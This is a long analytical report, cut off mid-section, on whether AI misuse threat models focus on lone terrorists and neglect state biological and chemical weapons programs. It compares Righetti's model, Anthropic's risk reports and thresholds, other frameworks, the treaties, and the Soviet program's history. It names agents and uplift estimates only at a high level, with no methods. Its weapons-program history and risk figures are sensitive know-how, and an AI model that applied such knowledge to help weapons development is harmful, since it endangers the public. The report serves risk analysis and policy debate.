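# State weapons programs and terrorist-centred models of AI misuse

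## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know first?

Biological weapons harm people, animals or crops with disease-causing organisms, and chemical weapons harm them with poisons. Governments ran the largest efforts to make either kind. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Great Britain, South Africa, Iraq and Japan among the countries that have had biological weapons programs. The Soviet Union ran much of its program through an organisation named Biopreparat, and South Africa's apartheid government called its program Project Coast.

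Analysts who ask how AI could help someone make such weapons usually picture a terrorist instead, often working alone, who gets from a chatbot the advice that a team of colleagues would otherwise have given. The think tank CSIS, for instance, frames the danger as bioterrorism in the title of its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and expects AI to speed up a long decline in the cost and skill required for such an attack.

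In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object to the dominance of this picture. They recall a White House briefing in 2023 at which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, produced a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. He said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson accept that the danger is real, but argue that AI companies and their advisers have fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglected states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. They don't claim that governments are the worse danger. The argument at issue here goes further and treats state programs as neglected evidence of how AI misuse might go.

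### Threat models, uplift and the other working terms

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, by what route, with what resources, and how bad it would be. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives an unusually explicit one. The "who" is an individual or a very small group, and the route is a virus engineered to start an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, works through six quantities:

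- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would still catch or stop
- what share would try in any one year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year under present conditions. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are averages over many years without such an epidemic and a rare year in which perhaps 2.5 million people die. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the AI-assisted case was lower, at 0.6%.

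Most of those entries stop making sense if the "who" changes. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, said he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate program. In that scenario, nobody decides to attack anyone, and the number of embittered biology graduates doesn't affect the risk. Righetti acknowledges this limit and says state misuse needs its own analysis.

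This report uses three terms for the actors it discusses. A state program is a government's organised effort to develop, make or stockpile biological, toxin or chemical weapons. A non-state group is an organised body, such as a cult or a terrorist organisation, that is not part of a government. A lone actor is an individual, or a handful of people, with no government or large organisation behind them.

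Uplift means how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the other tools they already have, such as a search engine and textbooks. Novice uplift goes to people with little relevant training, and expert uplift goes to trained specialists. Righetti's figures, which are assumptions about a future system rather than measurements of an existing one, show how the two can differ. With AI assistance, the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises from 1% to 11%. Among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, it rises from 20% to 40%. The specialists gain more percentage points, but the model counts about 20 million people in the first group and only 150,000 in the second, so novices account for most of the growth in the number of capable people, from 89,000 to 981,000. That number matters a great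 deal when the worry is that one person in many millions will turn violent, but much less when the worry is a government, which can hire the specialists it wants.

A known agent is a pathogen or chemical already recognised as a weapon, such as anthrax. A novel agent is one designed or altered to have new properties, such as a bacterium modified to resist the usual antibiotics. Novelty alone does not make an agent a useful weapon. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chemical Weapons*, the armies of the First World War screened tens of thousands of toxic compounds, but militaries have used or stockpiled only around 70 since then. Most poisons make poor weapons for reasons largely unrelated to their toxicity. The same course text predicts that AI-driven molecule design will lengthen the list of toxic compounds, but it may not lengthen the list of usable ones.

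Turning a design into a weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, an experienced technician who can see at a glance that a culture is going wrong may be unable to explain how they know. *How Biological Weapons Work*, a tutorial from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that some analysts think a weapons program can hardly start without this knowledge. It adds that automation has reduced the training some laboratory procedures require.

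Dual-use research produces results that can be used for medicine or defence, but also for weapons. Chemists looking for better insecticides in the late 1930s found the first nerve agents. Factories can be dual-use too. NTI judges that most countries with a pharmaceutical industry have the technical ability to produce biological weapons, so capability is a poor guide to which governments have a weapons program.

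### How the weapons differ, and what the treaties ban

Chemical weapons act quickly but harm only the people the chemical reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of it. A nerve agent such as sarin, for example, can kill quickly by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles.

Biological agents are slower and, in some cases, have no natural limit of that kind. Plague and smallpox, unlike anthrax, pass from person to person, and a contagious disease could spread across borders and around the world, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs warns in *Biological weapons*. Symptoms may take time to appear and may look like those of a natural outbreak. The National Academies' *Human and Agricultural Health Systems* describes the difficulty this causes doctors, and the same difficulty would help anyone hoping to deny an attack. A contagious disease can also infect the attacker's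 own population.

Toxins have features of both biological and chemical weapons. They are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans, but they don't multiply or spread from one victim to the next. Both main treaties cover them.

The older of those treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention. Before it, governments had only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons but left states free to develop and store them. The convention opened for signature in 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons, to destroy any they hold, and to help nobody else get them. Because the ban depends on a pathogen's intended use, a government may keep dangerous pathogens for vaccines or protective work,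 in types and quantities that the work justifies. A legal laboratory and an illegal one can therefore contain much the same things.

The convention has no system of inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto the request. In a message to delegates in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

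Those delegates have been trying to do something about it since 2022, when a review conference put verification back on the agenda after what its president called a 21-year deadlock. By late August 2026 they had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5% of a draft report and had five working days left, in December, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage somewhat overstates their progress, because the draft's compliance section settles only what future talks about verification might cover and does not set up inspections. Rules on transfers of materials and technology were still in dispute, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes, and the next review conference, in 2027, has to decide what to do with the result. Even without inspectors, CBW Events credits the convention with a major part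 in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators feared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much stronger instrument. The treaty's text (1993) outlaws making, storing and using chemical weapons and provides for their destruction. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. It also defines weapons by purpose. The OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suits that purpose. The rule covers chemicals that appear on no official list, including ones not yet invented.

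The difference is in verification. Members must declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit to confirm the declarations. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site at very short notice, and the suspected state may not refuse. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* sets out these powers and names three possible sources of a return of chemical weapons: state-sponsored programmes, terrorist or criminal groups, and lone individuals. Members finished destroying the last declared stockpiles in July 2023, under OPCW inspection, but this does not rule out stockpiles that states have hidden.

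The gap between the treaties limits what researchers can learn from past state biological programs. No inspectors look for these programs, so they can study only those that came to light some other way, and nobody knows how many others there were.

### Estimating from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely or how severe a future case is. The best-known argument for starting with one comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who said that people who predict from the details of their own plan tend to make errors that looking at similar cases would correct. For example, someone renovating a kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the builder's schedule, which is the inside view, or by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took, which is the outside view and usually gives a longer estimate.

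The method is most tempting where there is little direct evidence, and few subjects have less than this one. Righetti had no precedents for some steps of an epidemic started deliberately by a lone actor, and filled the gaps with reference classes built from other fields.

An estimate based on similar past cases depends on which cases count as similar. The kitchen can be grouped with the neighbours' kitchens, with kitchens in houses of the same age, or with kitchens by the same builder, and the estimate may differ for each group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when an event can be classified in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. A future attempt to make a biological weapon with AI, for example, can be classified with terrorist plots, state programs, or projects by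 trained scientists of any allegiance.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek splits the problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is which class yields the event's true probability. He thinks it dissolves once we accept that every probability is conditional, the probability of one thing *given* another. The chance of a mass-casualty attack given that a government holds the weapon and the chance given that a lone actor does are then both sound, and they don't contradict each other. The epistemological question is which of those probabilities should guide a person who has to act. Hájek concedes that this question remains, and it is the one that matters to a company deciding whom to test its models against.

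A traditional rule for choosing a reference class, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific class for which good figures exist. The rule helps little here because the most specific class, state programs that used capable AI systems, has no public record to count. One has to use a broader class, and there are several to choose from. When two broader classes each have good figures but their overlap has none, the common view after Reichenbach is that no inference may be drawn. Thorn disputes this view in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*.

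States are not always the safer reference class, even if one debate has a history of neglecting them. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, recounts that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite a stream of CIA warnings that spring and summer.

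### The argument, step by step

The case for treating state programs as a neglected reference class runs as follows.

1. State programs have caused or threatened more harm with biological and chemical weapons than terrorists have.
2. Models of AI misuse largely set states aside.
3. States remain interested in such weapons.
4. AI helps states at least as much as it helps lone actors.
5. Therefore threat models of AI misuse should change to take states into account.

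Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. The first combines two claims, "caused" and "threatened", and a reader may accept only one of them, since an unused stockpile threatened a great many people but may have killed no one. The second is a claim about what analysts and AI companies have written, including the safety frameworks in which the companies publish the dangers they test for, and it depends on whose writing one reads. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that security thinkers default to competition between states and so under-examine what AI will do for small violent groups.

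The third step is about the present, so a record of programs from the last century cannot settle it. The fourth could be false even if the first three are true, because a government with its own institutes and veteran scientists might gain less from an AI system than a beginner would. In that case the history would still be a reason to worry about states, but not about their use of AI.

The last step needs more support than the first four provide. A company can refuse to answer a suspicious stranger, but it has much less control over a government that trains its own systems or downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that make it up so that anyone can run it. Someone could therefore accept that states are the larger danger and still keep the tests and safeguards aimed at lone actors, on the grounds that those are the people such measures can stop.

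## Do AI misuse models leave states out?

Early writing on catastrophic AI risk explicitly gave more weight to terrorists than to governments. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside discuss biological weapons under the heading of bioterrorism. They acknowledge that some governments still run weapons programs, but judge that non-state actors may be the more significant risk. Their examples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, Islamic State and disturbed individuals.

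Later documents vary more. Some analysts still model only a lone actor, but the AI company Anthropic has had a separate threshold since 2025 for attackers with the money and staff of a small government program, although it no longer describes them that way.

### A model of one kind of attacker

Righetti's estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is the fullest quantified model of the subject, but it covers only "lone wolves". Righetti defines a lone wolf as an individual or a group of up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of posting anthrax letters in 2001, fits this definition, but Aum Shinrikyo doesn't because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The estimate is also limited to diseases that spread from person to person and cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within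 three years, which excludes anthrax.

The model's inputs describe individuals. Righetti assumes that in a given year about 3 in 10 million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus, as would about 3 in 100 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In the model, AI coaching doubles the second rate but does not change the first, and one in five attacks grows into an epidemic. If AI systems helped attackers find a suitable virus, as well as coaching them through the laboratory work and the planning, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

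A comparable model of states would need different inputs: the number of secret programs, the chance that AI lets one overcome an obstacle it otherwise couldn't, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape.

Righetti's classification of possible attackers includes governments. The lowest of its five levels is untrained individuals with $10,000 to $1 million, and the highest is world-class teams with up to $10 billion. The top two levels plausibly or probably involve a state. For scale, Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological program, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. The calculation includes only the individuals at the bottom, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

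Lone attackers also appear in arguments that are not specifically about them. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the think tank RAND, disputes the importance of tacit knowledge in making biological weapons. That question matters to governments as much as to terrorists, yet one of the paper's case studies is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

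### Anthropic's two threat models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with a different attacker.

In the first scenario, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known biological or chemical agents. Anthropic reasons that people with modest means sometimes attempt mass murder, that such weapons could greatly increase the number of victims, and that a sufficiently capable AI system could raise novices to the level of experts. It prioritizes diseases with pandemic potential. Chemical weapons rank lower because an attacker would probably need many separate attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and authorities could notice the early ones. The company cites Righetti's model as evidence that AI could make these attacks materially more likely.

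This threat model meets Anthropic's own selection criteria only through an exception. The company gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also notes that terrorists' chemical and biological attacks have been rare, with limited casualties. The case for starting with lone actors therefore depends on the expectation that AI will let novices do what they have so far failed to do.

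The second threat model concerns moderately resourced attackers, such as a team with expert backing, who develop novel agents capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic notes that treaties prohibit such "programs" and says there is credible evidence that secret ones are operating, citing the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties. That report is about governments, so the evidence cited for this threat model concerns states, even though the model isn't limited to them.

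AI would act in such a program somewhat like a team of world-class specialists, helping to generate hypotheses and refine designs. A catastrophe would still require someone to make a well-resourced attempt, succeed, and then release the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Because Anthropic includes accidental release, its account covers the kind of leak that worries Ashish Jha most.

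In February, Anthropic had done much less about the danger of novel weapons than about that of known ones. Automated filters checked conversations with its stronger models in real time and blocked help with known weapons. The company had not extended these filters to all the scientific work that a well-resourced program might want help with, because it said this would hinder legitimate research. It was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify the resulting harm to society. Partly as a result, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as "low" with substantial uncertainty, compared with "very low but not negligible" for known weapons.

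Anthropic also tested for the two risks differently. For known agents, it had run a controlled trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. For novel agents, it had experts work with the model on difficult biological problems and assessed whether the results were alarming. But it had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most to such a program, so it could not say with much confidence what the tests for novel agents should look for.

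The choice of attacker also affected how well Anthropic protected its model weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run a model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic said its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. The change log of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reasoning. In May 2025 the company removed insiders working for a foreign government from the scope of its security standard because the danger it had in mind was large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which theft was less likely to cause. This is reasonable if the attacker is one violent person among millions of users, but it is a poor fit for a government, which needs only one copy of the weights.

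The February report mentions one government, that of the United States, as a customer. Anthropic serves Claude without the filters to people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, on isolated, government-accredited networks, and notes that millions of people hold such clearances. Clearance checks can screen out a disloyal individual, but they don't protect against a program that the government itself has ordered. Neither threat model considers that possibility.

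### From "state programs" to "a well-resourced team"

Anthropic's thresholds used to name states. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to refer instead to threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, it changed the wording again, to a "well-resourced team".

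A model crosses the newest of these thresholds, as it stood in July 2026, if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.

Going by the spending estimates that Righetti collected, this description fits South Africa's program far better than the Soviet one, which cost more than a thousand times as much. It also fits Aum Shinrikyo, which spent around $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The threshold classifies attackers by their resources, regardless of whether they work for a government. This has some merit, since a model developer usually can't tell who is using an account. But it also means there is no separate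 threat model for a program on the Soviet scale, with thousands of its own specialists.

Besides changing the description of the attacker, the May revision lowered the damage threshold from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. It also raised the capability threshold, so that an AI model now has to replace the missing expert, where the February wording required only that it "significantly help" such a team.

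In the system card released with Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the new threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under February's wording, saying so would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 did not cross the new threshold either, again with some uncertainty.

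*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the verdict depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for this threshold known to the reviewers dated from May 2026. Including well-funded programs improves a threat model, but the evidence that an AI model falls short of the threshold is still largely expert opinion.

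The safeguards became broader as the threshold became harder to cross. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, and explained why in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). One reason was the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic said access to the raw capabilities of leading AI models could accelerate those programs. In August it narrowed the filters, which cut the biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted. By the summer, Anthropic had therefore closed much of the gap it had described in February, but in doing so it had limited the help available to the professional biologists it had worried about. It has since begun to offer vetted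 researchers fuller access.

### Putting numbers on well-resourced attackers

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 went on to estimate the danger from novel weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the figures:

- Each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a well-resourced attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
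- Each success has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of leading to the weapon's release, mostly on purpose.

The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three ranges gives probabilities a tenth as large, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500, so the overall estimates would fit a world with about ten potential attackers. Ten is a plausible number of governments but far too low for lone actors, since Righetti estimates that 89,000 individuals could engineer a virus even without AI coaching.

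Righetti's result can be compared only roughly with Anthropic's estimates. Anthropic expects the potential damage from such a weapon to be at least ten times that of COVID-19, and its February report quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths for that pandemic. Ten times as many deaths comes to at least 140,000 expected deaths a year at the top of Anthropic's range of probabilities, and a few hundred at the bottom. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 a year for lone actors coached by AI falls between the two. The estimates rest on different assumptions and were not designed to be compared, but they do not support the view that lone actors are clearly the larger part of the risk.

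thezvi thinks several of Anthropic's percentages are too low. If the potential attackers include large nations that believe they can succeed, the historical record suggests they would try more often than 1% to 10% of the time. The figure for release also seems to him to ignore past accidents. He may be right or wrong about this, but the disagreement shows where a reference class of state programs would be useful. How often governments have started such programs, how often the programs worked, and how often something got out are questions about the past, and the answers would bear directly on each of the three percentages. Terrorist plots can't supply them.

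### Other developers and the law

Other companies' frameworks have drawn similar lines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) set a lower threshold at AI help that enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat, and a higher one at help that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) had a threshold for help to attackers with low to medium resources. None of these thresholds named governments. An expert could work for a government, but the text gave testers no reason to consider a state laboratory in particular.

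| Model or threshold | Attacker | Skill and means | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Up to five people acting for themselves | No training up to a doctorate; $10,000 to $1 million | Virus that starts an epidemic |
| Anthropic, known weapons, July 2026 | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known agent with potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, state programs, March 2025 | State programs | Moderate resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
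| Anthropic, novel weapons, February 2026 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Moderate resources | Novel agent far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | Millions of dollars; recent doctorates from leading universities | Novel agent as damaging as COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, lower threshold, April 2025 | Novices | Basic technical background | Known biological or chemical threat |
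| OpenAI, higher threshold, April 2025 | Experts | Specialist training | Highly dangerous novel threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unspecified | Low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |

According to a 2026 industry safety report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading AI developers had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

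Lawmakers didn't require developers to focus on terrorists. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the definition does not depend on who receives the help. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, refers to "malicious actors" without specifying who they are. It covers AI that lowers the barriers for such actors, which fits novices best, and AI that increases the impact they could achieve, which would fit a government at least as well. It also covers accidents. A developer could comply with either text using a threat model built around states.

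### Why lone actors come first

The most carefully reasoned case for focusing on terrorists is that AI may make the biggest difference to people with the least capability. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to help them. Under Anthropic's criteria, AI must similarly play a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies already contribute. If a government would have built a weapon without AI, then AI hasn't added to the danger, however destructive the weapon is.

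A related reason is that governments already have experts. According to thezvi, Anthropic presumed in its August report that AI would make little difference to well-resourced attackers who want known weapons, since they could already make them. He objects that making a task much easier still matters, and that the presumption is close to true by definition if "well-resourced" means able to do the job. The objection is a good one, because funding a weapons program doesn't guarantee that its scientists can build the weapon. Assuming that well-funded programs succeed leaves out the governments that tried and struggled, which AI might help most.

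Companies also focus on novices because they are easier to study. A developer can recruit people with a basic scientific education, give half of them an AI system and compare the results, but it can't do this with a secret weapons program. Anthropic concedes that its threat model for novel weapons is inherently difficult to connect to tests of what a model can do, and Righetti kept to one narrow scenario for depth and rigour. Ease of study explains much of the imbalance, but it isn't evidence of which actors pose the greater danger.

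A developer that doubts it can keep a foreign intelligence service out of its systems may prefer to concentrate on the customers it can refuse. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels for AI that crosses Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. That level aims to stop most operations by the leading cyber powers, and Anthropic says it can't commit to reaching it alone. Wider filters also risk blocking legitimate research, because a weapons scientist's questions look much like a vaccine researcher's.

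Finally, governments have something to lose if they use such a weapon, so others can deter them by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence works much less well against someone who expects to die in the attack. But it is an incomplete reason for leaving states out of a threat model, because a threat of retaliation does not prevent an accident.

### How far the criticism holds

Hersman and Nelson's phrase "lone wolf virus terrorist" describes Righetti's model almost exactly, although Righetti chose that scope openly and asked for the missing work to be done. Hersman and Nelson also complain that chemical weapons are neglected, which is largely true of Anthropic. The company keeps them under review but puts pandemics first. Neither of its threat models includes explosives, which Hersman and Nelson also consider neglected. But Anthropic does look for misuse of Claude in developing conventional weapons,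 one of seven kinds of harm covered in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026).

Organised terrorist groups fit these models most awkwardly. Aum Shinrikyo had too many people working on weapons to meet Righetti's definition and too much money to fit Anthropic's first threat model. The only threshold that covers it is one Anthropic originally wrote for governments.

The charge that AI misuse models leave states out was fair when the main safeguards covered only known weapons and novices were the main worry. By late 2026 it is out of date for Anthropic, which cites state programs among its reasons for blocking biology questions and has estimated the risk from attackers of roughly that size. "Largely set aside" is too strong if it means that developers ignore capable attackers, but it is still about right for the detailed modelling. Anthropic's second threat model comes closest to an exception,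 but it treats a government as just a richer user seeking expert advice from the company's AI model. A government can also run an AI system on its own computers, store a weapon for decades, or lose control of what is in its laboratories. Anthropic's threat model includes only the last of these, as one word in its account of how a weapon might be released.

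## What did the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs do?

The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid their weapons programs, and historians know much about them mainly because all three governments fell. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, South Africa's white minority government gave way to an elected one in 1994, and a US-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Scientists then talked about their work and documents became public, so these three cases may not be typical of programs whose governments survived.

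The Soviet program caused far less harm than it could have caused.

### The Soviet Union and Biopreparat

After the First World War, the Red Army continued the chemical and biological weapons work begun under the tsars, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. The Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 but interpreted it as a promise not to use such weapons first, and kept developing them.

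The Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it began a massive expansion of its program at the same time. The program became the largest and most sophisticated of its kind that any country has had. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian organisation making vaccines and other drugs.

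The Soviet program was partly meant to help the country catch up in biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons, and military money then paid for laboratories that Soviet biologists badly needed. In a paper for the National Defense University, Raymond Zilinskas writes that the top leaders of the Communist Party and the military's General Staff made the main decisions. They codenamed the work on weapons against people Ferment and the work on weapons against crops and livestock Ekology.

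Staff estimates are rough. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, a post on a political blog, repeats accounts that put Biopreparat's workforce at 30,000 at its peak, with another 10,000 working directly for the Ministry of Defence. Most of them were not weapons scientists. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at between 1,000 and 2,000. Many employees did ordinary pharmaceutical work, or saw only one fragment of a project and did not know its purpose. Righetti cites an estimate of $35 billion for the whole Soviet effort, which would be about fifty times the cost of the American one.

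Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Leitenberg explained in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), his testimony to the US Congress, that both superpowers had at first used ordinary selection to find hardier and more virulent strains. Biopreparat's task was to create novel agents, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Of the known agents, smallpox could probably have done the most harm, because countries stopped vaccinating against it once the World Health Organization had declared it eradicated in 1980. The government also relied heavily on standby factories, which it could have switched to weapons production as a war approached. Counting only filled bombs and warheads would therefore understate the threat, but most of the weapons these factories could have made in wartime never existed.

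The program's known harm is tiny by comparison, and most of it came from one accident. In April and May 1979, people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been shortly before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from a military microbiology site to the city's southern limit, parallel to the wind just before the outbreak. Livestock had died along the same line farther out. Contaminated meat would not have sickened people in a straight line downwind of the site, and they concluded that anthrax had escaped from it into the air. They traced 77 patients, of whom 66 died.

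The site, Compound 19, belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Popular accounts often attribute the accident to Biopreparat, which did not run the site.

Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that the anthrax leaked because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. This explanation is plausible. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown the other way, over the rest of the city. That estimate is a guess that depends on how much anthrax escaped, which nobody outside the site has been able to establish. Citing a colleague, he put the death toll at more than 100, higher than Meselson and colleagues did.

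There were few other deaths. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak killed three people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. Some researchers trace it to a weapons test on a nearby island, though others doubt the link. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, died after accidentally infecting himself with Marburg virus in the laboratory.

Alibek was the most senior insider to speak publicly, so much of what people believe about the program comes from him, but researchers have disputed some of his claims. He suggested that the Red Army had spread tularemia, a bacterial disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Researchers who later studied the outbreak thought a natural cause was more likely, since war had ruined the harvest and the rodents that carry the disease had multiplied. Outside specialists have also questioned his claims that Soviet scientists combined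 smallpox with other viruses. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) also drew on interviews with other former participants, so it is a safer guide where Alibek is the only witness.

Soviet biology's late start held the program back, and so did secrecy. According to the paper for the National Defense University, Biopreparat's scientists learned some of what they knew about their organisation's origins, plans and achievements from military colleagues who spoke carelessly at work or in relaxed moments. Researchers who have to learn about their own program this way will probably repeat one another's mistakes.

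The program came to light slowly. After British and West German newspapers reported a disaster at Sverdlovsk, US intelligence analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. The National Security Archive recounts that they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. This evidence was suggestive, but the Soviet government kept blaming tainted meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade. The program's size became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed that it was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

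The end of the Soviet program is harder to date. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to close it down, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas note that the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the weapons work continued under the new Russian state at least into the 1990s. Biopreparat shrank quickly after 1991 and lost more than half its scientists, many of them to laboratories in the West. The military sites stayed closed to foreigners, and PBS Frontline reported that Western inspectors had never entered the one at Sverdlovsk.

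### Iraq's chemical and biological weapons

Iraq ran separate chemical and biological programs. Its army used chemical weapons for years, on a scale not seen since the First World War. The biological program started later and was smaller and better hidden. It produced munitions, but Iraq never fired them.

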